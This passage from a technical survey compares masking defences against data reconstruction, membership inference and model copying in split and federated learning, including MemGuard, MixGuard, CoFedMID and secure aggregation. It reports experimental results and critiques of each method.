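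*LightSplit* has no formal guarantee and evaluates privacy only against reconstruction. Its reduction in traffic is more certain. For five clients training on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, it cut the data exchanged eightfold, from 152.6 to 19.1 gigabytes.

### A secret mask on each phone

The server knows R, so it can apply the same projection to its own photos and train an attack on the results. *PriMask* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2022) gives each phone a different, secret mask to try to prevent this. The mask is a small neural network whose output has the same size as its input. The phone runs its raw data through the mask and sends the result to the server, which processes it with its usual network. The server does not need to retrain that network or know which phones use a mask.

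A third company, which the phones' owners have to trust, makes the masks. It trains a generator that turns random numbers into the weights of a new mask. At each step, the generator produces M masks and adjusts itself to reduce

L = (1/M) Σ L_task − (λ/M) Σ L_attack

With λ = 0, the generator only learns to make masks that the server's network can handle, so training it doesn't require knowing what the attacker wants. With a positive λ, the method is another kind of adversarial training, because the generator also trains against stand-in attackers, one for each mask, that try to reconstruct the data or infer a chosen attribute.

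Jiang and colleagues tested attribute inference on two tasks. The first was recognising a person's activity from a phone's motion sensors, and the private attribute was which of 30 people was carrying the phone. The second was estimating discomfort from sensors that students wore around a city, and the private attribute was which of ten zones the student was in. The server had obtained one phone's mask and used it to attack the other phones.

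| Task | Mask | Task accuracy | Attack | Blind guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | None | 92.5% | 84% | 3.3% |
| Activity | λ = 0 | 87.6% | 28.3% | 3.3% |
| Activity | Trained against the attack | 87.5% | 17% | 3.3% |
| Discomfort | None | 99.2% | 42% | 10% |
| Discomfort | λ = 0 | 98.3% | 14.2% | 10% |
| Discomfort | Trained against the attack | 80.1% | 11% | 10% |

The paper's text gives 28.3% and 17% in the opposite order, but this seems to be a mistake, because that order would contradict the conclusion that adversarial training helped.

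The discomfort task shows the appeal of a mask that doesn't target a particular attribute. The basic version removed most of the attack's advantage and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Training against the attack added only three more points of protection and lowered accuracy by 18 points.

Collusion lets the server train an adaptive attack on a phone's mask. In the activity test, such an attack identified the person using that mask 63% of the time. The attack works less well on other phones because their masks scramble the data differently.

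Jiang and colleagues simulated 1,000 phones and let up to 800 of them give their masks to the server. The attack on the remaining phones became more accurate until about ten phones were colluding, then levelled off at around 20%. The attacker probably learned little from further masks about the particular mask it was trying to reverse. By the measure used earlier, its advantage was 0.17, compared with 0.83 on raw data, though it was still about six times as accurate as a blind guess.

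They also tested reconstruction, using handwritten digits and photos of drivers. For the driver photos, the basic mask lowered task accuracy from 98.5% to 93.4%. A server with one phone's mask could reconstruct only rough outlines of a car window and a driver from other phones' data. It could also get such outlines by averaging the training photos.

All this protection depends on secrecy. A server that obtained enough pairs of raw and masked data from one phone could train an attack against that phone without data from the others. The company that makes the masks could do the same to every phone.

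Mask quality also varies. Of 100,000 masks for the activity task, fewer than 2% brought accuracy below 80%, but the worst brought it down to 52%. The company can test each mask on a small set of samples and replace the bad ones.

### Mixing a text with others

In language model training, the label at each position is the next word of the text, so a server that receives the labels also receives the text, as Liu and colleagues point out. Split systems for language models therefore often use the U-shaped version of split learning, which keeps the labels on the client.

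Chen and colleagues use this arrangement in MixGuard, which hides each private text among others:

1. The client inserts secret random tokens (words or parts of words) into its texts.
2. It runs the private text and k − 1 other texts through its first layers. The other texts come from a collection the server does not have.
3. It combines the k sets of activations, H, into m weighted sums using a secret matrix A. It then scrambles the sums with a second secret matrix, B, and sends BAH.
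4. The server runs its layers on each of the m messages and returns the results.
5. The client undoes B, then adds or subtracts the results so that the other texts roughly cancel.
6. A small correction network reduces the remaining error, and the client's last layers finish the computation.

For the cancellation to work, the weights aᵢⱼ in A and the secret signs vᵢ, each +1 or −1, must satisfy

Σᵢ vᵢaᵢⱼ = 1 for the private text, and 0 for every other text

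For example, let h be the activations of the private text and u those of one other text. The client could form the sums 1.5h + 2u and 0.5h + 2u. Subtracting the second from the first leaves h.

The server's layers are not linear, so their results cancel only approximately. For example, if a layer squared its input, and h and u were both 1, the client would get 3.5² − 2.5² = 6 instead of 1. The client therefore trains the correction network on public texts, for which it can safely ask the server for the right result. It also adds noise to the gradients it sends, and adds more when the correction error is larger.

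Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on several tasks. The main attack on the activations, SIP, trains a network to turn them back into text. Its score, from 0 to 1, measures how much the recovered text overlaps with the original.

| Task | Performance: no mask | MixGuard | SIP: no mask | MixGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) | 83.8% | 84.6% | 0.62 | 0.14 |
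| Judging whether one text implies another (RTE) | 87.0% | 86.6% | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 46.9% | 45.5% | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| Turning facts into sentences (WebNLG, scored by BLEU) | 43.2 | 39.7 | 0.66 | 0.08 |

The loss is small except on WebNLG. In the same tests, DP-Forward, Du and colleagues' noise method, reached only 58.5% on RTE, and SIP still scored 0.54. MixGuard increases computing time from 0.037 to 0.113 seconds per text and the data exchanged from 8 to 40 megabytes. Chen and colleagues estimate that an encrypted alternative would take more than an hour per text.

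It is less clear that the mixing itself provides the protection. When Chen and colleagues removed the correction network but kept the mixing on CoLA, where they had not used secret tokens, SIP's score rose to 0.59, almost as high as with no mask. The correction network runs on the client after the server has finished, so it can affect the messages only through training. On GSM8K, where the client did insert secret tokens, SIP scored only 0.10 without the correction network. Removing the tokens and keeping everything else, including the correction network, raised its score from 0.04 to 0.27.

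Chen and colleagues also trained attacks that imitated the mixing with their own random matrices. The best of these scored 0.26 on CoLA and 0.29 on GSM8K, higher than SIP's scores against MixGuard but well below those for unmasked activations.

A more direct attack may be possible. However the client chooses A and B, the private text's activations are a weighted sum of the m messages the server receives, so the server has to find only m weights. In the tests that varied the number of mixed texts, m was just 3. The server could search for weights that turn the messages into activations resembling those of real text. The paper's adaptive attacks did not include this search. They either gave all the messages to a neural network or added them up first. The tests also covered only reconstruction, so they don't show whether a server could infer an attribute, such as a text's topic or its author's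 gender, directly from the mixed messages.

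## How can shared predictions be masked?

Shi and colleagues showed that a server in federated distillation can infer membership from a client's scores on public photos. A client can mask its scores by making them less detailed or by distorting them. Researchers have mostly tested such masks on prediction services, where anyone can submit a photo and see the scores, so the results may not fully apply to federated distillation.

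### Why confidence reveals membership

An overfitted model is more confident about its training examples than about new ones, because training keeps raising the probability it gives to their correct labels. For example, in *MemGuard*, Jia, Salem and colleagues (2019) trained a network to sort people into 30 groups by the places they had visited. It classified every training record correctly but only 60% of new ones. An attack can be as simple as guessing "member" whenever the model's highest score is above a cut-off.

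Suppose a client's scores for a photo are 0.93 for "cat", 0.06 for "dog" and 0.01 for "horse". The client could send only the highest score ("cat", 0.93), only the label ("cat"), or rounded scores (0.9, 0.1 and 0).

Sending only the highest score gives little protection, because the simple attack needs only that score. Rounding the scores also gives little protection. Jia and colleagues tested an attacker who rounds the scores to one decimal place before training and using its classifier, which amounts to attacking a client that rounds them. On the location data, this attack was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 73.0% for exact scores. The results on hospital records and tissue images were just as close.

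A bare label hides the confidence completely, but an attacker who knows the right label can still check whether the model got it right. The gap attack guesses "member" if it did and "non-member" if it did not. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy is

1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy) / 2

For the location network, this comes to about 69.8%. Sending only labels also gives the other clients less to learn from, since they no longer see, for example, that a picture of a cat looks a little like a dog.

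### How MemGuard distorts the scores

MemGuard (Jia et al.) sends all the scores but changes some of them. The defender first trains its own membership classifier as a stand-in for the attacker's.

In the first phase, MemGuard looks for the smallest change to the scores that makes the stand-in undecided, so that it gives a 50% chance of membership. The change must leave the predicted label in place, and the new scores must still be probabilities that add up to 1. To guarantee the second condition, the search adjusts the logits and then converts them into probabilities. It minimises

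|h(s′)| + c₂ × max(0, highest other logit − logit of the predicted label) + c₃ × ‖s′ − s‖₁

where s and s′ are the original and changed probabilities, and h is the stand-in's raw output, which is zero when it is undecided. The second term penalises a change of label, and the third keeps the distortion small. After each success, the search multiplies c₃ by 10 and looks for a smaller change, until it can no longer find one that works.

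The second phase decides how often to use the change. Let d be its size, the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new scores, and let B be the average distortion the defender will accept. MemGuard applies the change with probability

p = min(B / d, 1)

and otherwise sends the true scores. If the change would not bring the stand-in closer to 50%, p is zero. Jia and colleagues write ε for the budget B, but it has nothing to do with the ε of differential privacy.

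Suppose the smile detector scores "smiling" at 0.98 and "not smiling" at 0.02, and the first phase finds that changing these scores to 0.80 and 0.20 would make the stand-in's output inconclusive. Then d is 0.18 + 0.18 = 0.36. With a budget of 0.18, the phone sends the changed scores half the time.

If the choice were made at random for each query, an attacker could submit the same photo many times, get both sets of scores, and work out from their frequencies which was the original. MemGuard therefore derives the choice from the photo using a hash function, so the same photo always gets the same answer. This may work less well in federated distillation, where the client's model changes between rounds and the server receives a series of scores for the same public photo.

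The distortion can range from 0 to 2. On the location data, an average distortion of about 0.8 reduced the accuracy of every attack that Jia and colleagues tested to 50%, from as much as 81.1% without a mask. On the tissue images, an average of about 0.7 was enough. The mask changed no predicted labels. A defence that combines three networks trained on separate data also reduced the main attack's accuracy to 50% on the location data, but it changed 56% of the labels.

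A distortion of 0.8 shifts 40% of the total probability from some classes to others. This may not matter to a user who only wants the top label. In federated distillation, however, the other clients train on these probabilities, so accuracy can change even if the top labels don't.

### Why hiding the scores is not enough

MemGuard cannot affect the gap attack, because it never changes a label. Jia and colleagues' own accuracy figures show how much this leaves exposed:

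| Data | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap attack | Best attack they tested, no mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 100% | 60.3% | 69.8% | 81.1% |
| Texas hospital records | 99.98% | 51.6% | 74.2% | 74.0% |
| Tissue images | 99.0% | 72.0% | 63.5% | 63.3% |

On the hospital records and tissue images, the gap attack would have done slightly better than every attack tested on unmasked scores. MemGuard stopped those attacks from working, reducing them to 50% accuracy, but it did not remove the leak. Most of the attacks sorted the scores from highest to lowest before classifying them, which discards the information about whether the predicted label is right.

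*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) calls this kind of defence confidence masking. It presents attacks that use only labels but can infer more than the gap attack does. The idea is that a model's label is harder to change for a photo it was trained on than for other photos. One attack adds random noise to many copies of a photo and counts how often the model still gives the right label. Another looks for the smallest change to the photo that produces a wrong label.

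For a simple linear classifier with two classes, this works exactly as well as seeing the confidence. If the model gives a class probability p, the photo's distance from the boundary between the two classes is

log(p / (1 − p)) / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of the model's weight vector. An attacker who can measure the distance therefore learns the same thing as one who sees p. Choquette-Choo and colleagues expected this to hold approximately for deep networks too, and their results bear it out. The last column shows the random-noise attack, which used 10,000 queries and gave the same result with and without MemGuard.

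| Data | Gap attack | Attack on scores: no mask | Attack on scores: MemGuard | Label-only attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas hospital records | 73.9% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 80.3% |
| Shopping records | 67.1% | 86.1% | 50.0% | 87.4% |
| Locations | 72.1% | 92.6% | 50.0% | 89.2% |
| Census records | 58.7% | 59.9% | 50.0% | 58.7% |

Choquette-Choo and colleagues suggest checking any new mask against the gap attack. If an attack on the masked scores does much worse than the gap attack, the mask is probably hiding the leak from that attack without removing it. To remove the leak, a defence has to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy, which it can't do by changing the scores alone.

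The networks in these tests had memorised a lot of their training data. The location network, for instance, trained on only 1,600 records, and attacks on image networks weakened steadily as the training set grew. In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) conclude that such attacks are only a weak threat under realistic conditions, and that relying on them to measure privacy can lead developers to sacrifice accuracy unnecessarily. But a single client in federated learning often has little data, so its model may well overfit.

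Some attacks on the scores themselves also get past MemGuard. An attacker can calculate one statistic from the scores and apply a cut-off, without training a neural network. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends testing defences against such metric-based attacks and proposes a statistic called modified entropy. Ordinary entropy is low whenever a prediction is confident, but modified entropy is low only when the prediction is also right. If a model with two classes gives one of them 98%, ordinary entropy is about 0.10 whether the model is right or wrong, while modified entropy is 0.0008 if it is right and 7.7 if it is wrong.

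The likelihood-ratio attack of Carlini and colleagues also uses the probability of the correct label. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested it against MemGuard in *SIGuard*. MemGuard lowered the attack's AUC from 0.96 to 0.84 on location data, from 0.88 to 0.71 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.87 to 0.82 on the Texas hospital records. All three values are still far above the 0.5 of random guessing.

### What if the server cannot choose the photos?

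The strongest label-only attacks need many queries per photo. On CIFAR-10, Choquette-Choo and colleagues needed about 2,500 to match the best attack that uses the model's scores. Another attack shifts the photo by a pixel or two and needs only 5 or 9 queries. At its best, it beats the gap attack by three or four percentage points. Even the gap attack needs the model's label for the photo.

In federated distillation, a server can run these attacks directly only if it controls the public data, as it does in Shi and colleagues' tests. Even then, a client could easily notice thousands of near-copies of one photo, though five slightly shifted copies might go unnoticed.

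A server that cannot choose the public photos can test only those private photos that happen to be among them. It can also train a copy of the client's model on the scores and query the copy as often as it likes. But copies in Shi and colleagues' tests reproduced little of the client model's extra confidence on its private photos, so attacks through a copy should be weaker. The case against MemGuard is therefore stronger for prediction services than for federated distillation.

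Zheng and Li (2023), in *CMI*, point out that MemGuard is useless in ordinary federated learning, because the server receives the client's model and can calculate the undistorted scores itself.

### Randomising the client's labels

Zheng and Li change the training labels instead of the scores. In their tests, clients share model weights, but this mask changes the model, so a client could also use the mask when sharing predictions.

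Their attacker is a malicious server that targets one client:

1. The server chooses the photos it wants to test and trains the shared model to give each one its most likely wrong label.
2. It sends this model to the client.
3. The client trains on its own photos, which corrects the labels of any test photos it holds. Most of the others stay wrong.
4. After several rounds, the server sorts the test photos into two clusters according to the model's error on them.

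Ten of the 100 clients took part in each round, and the server selected its target in 16 of 100 rounds. An honest server would select a given client ten times on average, so 16 would not look impossible.

Zheng and Li designed their mask, RR-Label, for clients that have photos from only some of the classes. In their tests, each client had half of the classes. The usual defence, DP-SGD, left the attack 75.0% accurate on CIFAR-10. An attacker who knew only the client's classes could match that accuracy by guessing "member" for every photo from those classes. It would be right about all the members and about the half of the non-members that come from other classes. The attack was therefore probably detecting which classes the client held. This shortcut would not work if members and non-members came from the same population.

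RR-Label replaces some of the client's labels with random labels from classes the client lacks. The model then learns to predict every class, so photos from the missing classes no longer stand out.

| Data | Accuracy: no mask | Accuracy: RR-Label | Attack: no mask | Attack: RR-Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 84.2% | 55.1% | 99.3% | 56.2% |
| Texas hospital records | 52.9% | 39.5% | 91.5% | 55.3% |
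| CIFAR-10 | 81.0% | 63.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.7% | 28.2% | 98.0% | 54.8% |

The mask reduces the attack's success to near chance, but the shared model loses 13 to 29 points of accuracy. Zheng and Li used the same clustering attack with and without the mask, so they did not test a server that adapts to the false labels. It is also unclear from their algorithm whether its main setting, 0.15 to 0.3, is the chance of replacing a label or of keeping it, which would make a large difference to anyone reusing it.

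RR-Label might also help in federated distillation, where Shi and colleagues' first attack estimates a client's mix of labels from its predictions. It has no use when clients hold similar amounts of every class.

### Copying a client's model

The copying attack that Wan and colleagues study could be used for membership inference, but it has a different goal. A copy can label new photos as accurately as the original without containing any information about the original's training photos.

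In their attack, AdaMSA, the server does not know the design of the client's model. It combines the scores from the latest round T with those from the three rounds before it, and gives later rounds more weight:

target = Σ (t / Z) × pₜ, for t from T − 3 to T

Here pₜ is the client's scores in round t, and Z is the sum of the four round numbers. In round 10, the weights are 7/34, 8/34, 9/34 and 10/34. The server then trains its copy to reproduce these averages on the public photos. Using four rounds instead of one raised the copy's accuracy by more than two points in the harder tests. Wan and colleagues attribute this to the variety in the scores, which works like combining several slightly different models.

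The test of the attack used ten clients that held either handwritten digits or photos of house numbers. In the "unrelated public photos" row, the clients scored everyday pictures from CIFAR-10 instead of house numbers.

| Private data | Mask | Client's accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | None | 83.4% | 83.8% |
| Handwritten digits | Gaussian noise | 74.7% | 74.8% |
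| Handwritten digits | Laplace noise | 75.7% | 75.5% |
| House numbers | None | 71.1% | 71.3% |
| House numbers | Unrelated public photos | 53.6% | 53.8% |
| House numbers | Gaussian noise | 65.9% | 65.6% |
| House numbers | Laplace noise | 65.2% | 67.6% |

The noise made both the client's model and the copy less accurate. The copy was still about as accurate as the client's model in every case, and sometimes more accurate.

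The copy's accuracy in these results does not show that it contains private information or anything else specific to the client it copied. All ten clients held similar data and learned from the same combined scores, so any of them could end up with a model about as good as the target's.

### Adding noise where it disturbs a copy most

Wan and colleagues' defence, FedLP, adds noise to only one of the scores. It looks for the change that would most disrupt the training of a copy:

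maximise ‖G(θ, p′) − G(θ, p)‖₂ subject to ‖p′ − p‖₁ ≤ γ

Here p and p′ are the true and masked logits, γ limits the size of the change, and G is the gradient a copy would follow when learning from those logits. The client cannot see the server's copy, so it uses its own model from the previous round, θ, as a stand-in. Solving this exactly for every photo would take too much computing, so the client uses a shortcut in each round:

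1. It calculates its logits for all the public photos.
2. It draws one random number from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
3. For each class in turn, it tries adding that number to the class's logit for every photo, and measures the total change in the gradient.
4. It chooses the class with the largest change, adds the number to that class's logits and sends the result.

Wan and colleagues prove that this masking distorts the predictions other clients learn from by at most σ² / 4 on average. They measure the distortion by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The limit applies to a single client's scores in one round and does not guarantee the final accuracy.

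They also prove that, when the noise is small, putting it all on the best-chosen logit disturbs the copy's gradient at least as much as spreading the same total over all the logits. But this total is a sum of absolute values, while the distortion limit depends on the sum of squares, which is larger for concentrated noise. With ten classes, the same argument gives a limit of only σ² / 40 for the spread-out noise. FedLP may therefore disturb the other clients more as well.

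A better trade-off is still possible because the server sees each client's scores separately, while the other clients learn from a combination of all ten clients' scores, in which the noise partly averages out.

On the handwritten digits, when each mask limited the copy to 70% accuracy, clients using FedLP lost about 8 points less accuracy than those using Gaussian or Laplace noise. In the two house-number settings, however, limiting the copy to about 61% lowered the client's own accuracy by about 12 points, to about 59%, so the copy was still at least as accurate as the client's model.

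The shortcut may also be easy to undo, since it adds the same number to the same class for every public photo in a round. A server that knew this could compare each class's average score across rounds, estimate the shift and subtract it. AdaMSA does not include this step. Wan and colleagues did not test whether FedLP makes membership inference harder.

### Masking predictions inside encrypted inference

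Cryptography can stop a server from seeing predictions, but whoever receives them can still run an attack. In the system that Wang, Liu and colleagues study, a hospital offers a diagnostic model and a user submits a scan. The hospital splits the model, and the user splits the scan, into random shares held by three servers. The servers compute the prediction together without any one of them seeing the scan or the model. The user then combines the shares of the result to get the scores. The main threat here is the user, who could try to learn whether a particular patient's scan was in the hospital's training data.

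SIGuard runs MemGuard on the shares, so the user receives only the distorted scores. MemGuard's search takes different numbers of steps for members and non-members. On the Texas hospital records, for instance, no member needed more than 160 steps. A server working with the user could count the steps to infer membership, so SIGuard always takes the same number. To save time, SIGuard also cuts the search from as many as 6 × 300 steps to 3 × 10. A phone running MemGuard on its own might leak the same information through its response time.

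On a fast local network, SIGuard added about 1.1 seconds to a prediction that otherwise took 3.3 seconds with a ResNet34 network on CIFAR-10. On a slower network with a 20-millisecond delay, the mask alone took about two minutes. The predicted labels did not change. The accuracy of three attacks was:

| Data | Neural network: no mask | SIGuard | Modified entropy: no mask | SIGuard | Likelihood ratio: no mask | SIGuard |
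|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57.6% | 50.3% | 58.8% | 57.6% | 62.0% | 44.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.9% | 54.5% | 73.0% | 67.9% | 82.6% | 67.2% |
| Tissue images | 77.0% | 50.9% | 71.5% | 55.7% | 69.6% | 61.6% |
| Locations | 98.9% | 51.9% | 92.9% | 50.0% | 71.7% | 71.0% |
| Texas hospital records | 78.0% | 53.9% | 75.7% | 59.2% | 72.7% | 72.6% |

SIGuard works best against the neural-network attack, the kind that MemGuard's stand-in imitates. The likelihood-ratio attack still reached 67% to 73% accuracy on three of the datasets. On CIFAR-10 its accuracy fell to 44.1%, but an attacker who reversed its answers would be right 55.9% of the time.

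The likelihood-ratio figures for the location data understate the mask's effect. Without a mask, this attack had an AUC of 0.96, so some cut-off would have been right at least 86% of the time. The 71.7% accuracy came from a poor cut-off. The mask also made it harder to identify members with confidence. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack found nearly 10% of the members without the mask and fewer than 1% with it.

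Wang, Liu and colleagues leave label-only attacks out of scope, although these may account for most of the remaining leakage on CIFAR-100. A similar network in their tests correctly classified about 96.8% of its training images and 62.2% of new ones. The gap attack, which guesses that an image was used in training if the network classifies it correctly, would therefore be right 67.3% of the time. The two better attacks on the masked scores were right about as often, at 67.9% and 67.2%.

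## Can masking model updates stop membership inference without hurting accuracy?

In ordinary federated learning, the server receives each client's model, so distorting the predictions, as MemGuard does, gives no protection against the server. The client has to change its update, change how it trains, or combine its update with other clients' updates before the server receives it.

### Noise and partial updates

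The server receives updates over many rounds and can keep them all. To test whether a photo was used in training, it runs the photo through each saved model and tracks the error. The error usually falls further for a training photo than for a new one, and a small difference that recurs over 100 rounds is easier to detect than the same difference in a single model.

Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *United We Defend*, tested several defences against seven attacks of this kind. They simulated ten clients training a ResNet18 network on CIFAR-100. These are the results when five of the ten clients protected their updates:

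| What the five clients do | Average AUC of the attacks | AUC of the strongest attack | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.77 | 0.89 | 46% |
| Send only part of each gradient | 0.81 | 0.94 | 45% |
| Add noise | 0.66 | 0.74 | 28% |
| Train with DP-SGD | 0.60 | 0.92 | 41% |
| Use CoFedMID, the paper's own defence | 0.53 | 0.59 | 43% |

The averages here come from the seven individual results, because some of the averages printed in the paper do not match them.

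Sending only part of the gradient made the attacks slightly more successful, probably because this method keeps the largest entries, which reveal the most about memorised photos. Adding noise gave some protection but lowered accuracy by 18 points. The attack results varied widely between runs, which suggests that the noise ruined training in some runs and had little effect in others. If so, part of the apparent protection came from models that had learned too little to leak anything. When only two clients added noise, accuracy did not fall, but the average attack AUC was 0.80, no better than without a mask.

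Bai and colleagues found that protecting only some clients can make a protected client's photos easier to tell apart from other clients' photos, even when they are indistinguishable from photos nobody trained on. This happens because a protected client's model responds to its own training photos differently from the way unprotected clients' models respond to theirs.

### Training less on each photo

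CoFedMID works for a group of clients that trust one another, such as several devices with the same owner or hospitals under one administration. One member acts as coordinator, but it sees neither the others' data nor their models. The method has three parts:

1. In each round, the coordinator assigns every member some of the classes, and the member trains only on its photos from those classes. Together, the members cover all the classes. On CIFAR-100, each member's share shrinks from 50 classes to 20 as training goes on.
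2. From the tenth round, each member also reuses some of the photos it left out, choosing the ones that most improve its model on a separate validation set. An extra term in the training loss discourages the model from becoming too confident about them.
3. Each member adds noise to the last part of its model. The coordinator chooses the noise so that it cancels when the server averages the updates.

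For the third part, the coordinator draws a random number δ′ₖ for each member k and adjusts it to

δₖ = δ′ₖ − (wₖ / Σ wⱼ²) × Σ wⱼδ′ⱼ

where wₖ is the member's weight in the average. The weighted sum of the adjusted numbers is then zero. With two equally weighted members and random numbers 3 and 1, for example, the adjusted numbers are 1 and −1.

Most of the protection comes from the first part, which isn't a mask in the usual sense. With half of the clients taking part, it lowered the AUC of SeqMIA, the strongest attack on unprotected clients, from 0.89 to 0.59 without any noise. Reusing photos recovered about two points of accuracy but raised the AUC to 0.64, and adding noise lowered it back to 0.59. The model trained on most photos only about half as often as usual, so it had less opportunity to memorise them.

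The noise may also be easy to remove. As Bai and colleagues describe it, a member adds the same number to every weight it masks in a round. A server could estimate that number by comparing the average of those weights with their average in the previous global model, then subtract it.

When all ten clients used CoFedMID, accuracy fell by four points. Two other defences, which discourage overconfident predictions, lowered it by 14 and 21 points in the same test. CoFedMID also worked when clients had very different mixes of classes, a condition that makes membership much easier to infer. In this setting, the FedMIA-II attack found 76% of an unprotected client's members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. When two clients used CoFedMID, it found 0.2%.

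Some attacks still identified members in the test with five protected clients. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attack based on the error in each round found 3.3% of members, compared with 10.5% for unprotected clients. FTA-C found 4.2%, up from 2.2% without protection. Both figures are more than 30 times the rate from blind guessing, although the attacks' AUCs were only 0.50 and 0.52. Clients also take about 1.4 times as long to train, and the method assumes that every client in the group is honest.

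### Closing one leak in language-model updates

Training less on each record doesn't help against ProjRes, because the attack needs only one gradient. ProjRes targets clients that adapt a language model by training a small set of added weights and leaving the rest fixed.

For a linear layer, the gradient over a batch of texts is

G = Σ δᵢxᵢᵀ

where xᵢ is the layer's input vector for text i and δᵢ is the error signal that comes back through the network. Every row of G is therefore a weighted sum of the vectors in the batch. Suppose the batch contains two texts with vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The third number in every row is then zero. To test a text, the server checks how much of its vector it can build from the rows. It can build (1, 0, 0) completely, but (1, 0, 2) leaves a remainder of 2, so that text was not in the batch. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, so a text from outside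 the batch will usually leave a remainder.

Jiang and Shen (2026), in *FISGuard*, remove the remainder instead of covering it with noise. Before training, the server runs public texts through the model and finds the r directions in which their vectors vary most. It stores these directions in a fixed matrix Q. Clients then train only a second matrix, U, which acts on the shortened vector Qx, and the gradient they send becomes

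G = Σ δᵢ(Qxᵢ)ᵀ

In the example, Q might keep only the first two numbers of each vector. The text outside the batch then becomes (1, 0), which the server can build completely from the rows. Jiang and Shen prove that if the rows span all r directions, every text leaves a remainder of zero and ProjRes can do no better than chance. The rows can span all r directions only if r is no larger than the number of independent vectors that contributed to the update. A smaller r makes this condition easier to meet but leaves the model less information for its task.

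The tests used 30 clients, three text datasets, two language models (BERT and GPT-2 Large) and two ways of adding trainable weights. In most of the 12 combinations, the attack's AUC was close to 0.5 and accuracy stayed close to that of the unprotected model. Each test used only 100 members and 100 non-members, so an AUC near 0.5 has a margin of error of about 0.08. These samples are also too small to measure the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

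The proof covers only the remainder that ProjRes measures, as Jiang and Shen acknowledge. The client's update still depends on its texts, and the server knows Q. One of the attacks in *United We Defend* compares the update the client sent with the gradient a candidate record would produce. This attack doesn't use the remainder, so the proof doesn't rule it out. The experiments included no attack of this kind.

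### When the server plants the leak

The attacks so far use information that honest training leaks. A malicious server can instead alter the global model to make it leak more. In *Active Attribute Inference Against Well-Generalized Models In Federated Learning*, Gomes, Mendes and Vilela describe a server that has almost all of a person's record and tries to infer the one missing attribute. For example, it may have a numerical description of a photo and try to infer the person's gender.

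Before sending out the model, the server retrains the weights leading to one neuron so that the neuron responds differently to the target record than to any other record. During the clients' training, the target record's gradient at this neuron is positive if the attribute has one value and negative if it has the other, while the gradients for all other records are close to zero. Because the other records contribute so little, the server can still infer the attribute from the change in the neuron's weights when it sees only the sum of all the clients' updates.

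Gomes and colleagues tested the attack on CelebA face photos and on records of how people answered phone apps' permission requests. They measured its success with a version of the AUC that counts only false-positive rates up to 25%, on which random guessing scores 50%. For records in the training data, the attack scored about 80% or more on all six CelebA attributes, and over 90% on the highest-scoring one. On the app data, it scored over 70% for some attributes but was close to random guessing for another.

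The models in these tests had not overfitted. The CelebA model's accuracy was about 79% on both training and test photos, so the gap attack, which exploits the difference between the two, would have been no better than random guessing. Regularisation works by reducing overfitting, so it has little to correct here. Clipping large gradients does not help much either, because a neuron that responds to only one record has a small gradient. Gomes and colleagues cite earlier work in which an attacker evaded noise added to the clients' data by training the neuron on noisy versions of the target.

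Their main experiments did not test these arguments, because they did not include noise or regularisation. The argument about noise also does not apply if a client adds enough noise for a small ε, since the guarantee then holds even against a malicious server, whatever model it sends. The attack can evade only noise that is too weak to give a meaningful guarantee.

Their own defence checks for tampering by having each client compare the distribution of every neuron's weights in the relevant layer with that from the previous round. If the two differ by more than a threshold, the client restores the neuron's old weights and continues training. This detected nearly every attack and reduced the attacks' success to about the level of guessing.

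The client loses little when the alarm is right, because it discards only the altered neuron. False alarms are the main drawback, since they make the client discard genuine learning. They were close to zero in the round of the attack, but the experiments used the best threshold for each case, which a real client would not know in advance. Weights also change a lot in the first few rounds, so a threshold that works later can set off many false alarms early on. An alternative defense, in which the client leaves the system when the model's performance drops suddenly, had false-alarm rates of about 3% to 8% on the app data, and each false alarm would end the client's part in training. Gomes and colleagues note that an attacker might avoid detection by changing the weights more subtly.

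### Hiding an update in a sum

The server needs only the average of the clients' updates, so secure aggregation hides the individual ones. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts, so the numbers cancel when the server sums the updates.

Suppose three phones want to send the numbers 4, 7 and 2 for one weight in the model. They count from 0 to 99 and then start again at 0. Phones 1 and 2 agree on the secret number 61, phones 1 and 3 on 85, and phones 2 and 3 on 40.

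| Phone | Its number | Masks | Result | What it sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | + 61 + 85 | 150 | 50 |
| 2 | 7 | − 61 + 40 | −14 | 86 |
| 3 | 2 | − 85 − 40 | −123 | 77 |
| Total | 13 | 0 | 13 | 213, which becomes 13 |

The server learns that the total is 13. It learns nothing more from phone 1's 50, because each secret number was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99. But if phones 2 and 3 both work with the server and reveal their masks, it can recover the 4.

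In practice, two phones don't need to send each other a random number for every weight. They agree on one short secret and use it to generate the same long list of numbers. Choi, Sohn and colleagues (2020), in *Communication-Computation Efficient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning*, write client i's masked update as

θ̃ᵢ = θᵢ + R(bᵢ) + Σ R(sᵢⱼ) for j > i − Σ R(sᵢⱼ) for j < i

where θᵢ is the true update, sᵢⱼ is the secret that clients i and j share, and R turns a secret into a list of numbers.

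The extra secret bᵢ is needed because phones can lose their connection. If phone 3 disappears after the phones have agreed on their masks, the other two messages add up to 136, which becomes 36 instead of the true total of 11, because their masks with phone 3 have not cancelled. The remaining phones hold pieces of phone 3's secret and can help the server rebuild it and subtract those masks. Without the extra mask from b₃, the server could then unmask phone 3's message if it arrived late. For each phone, the others help the server remove either the masks that phone shares with other phones or its own extra mask, but never both.

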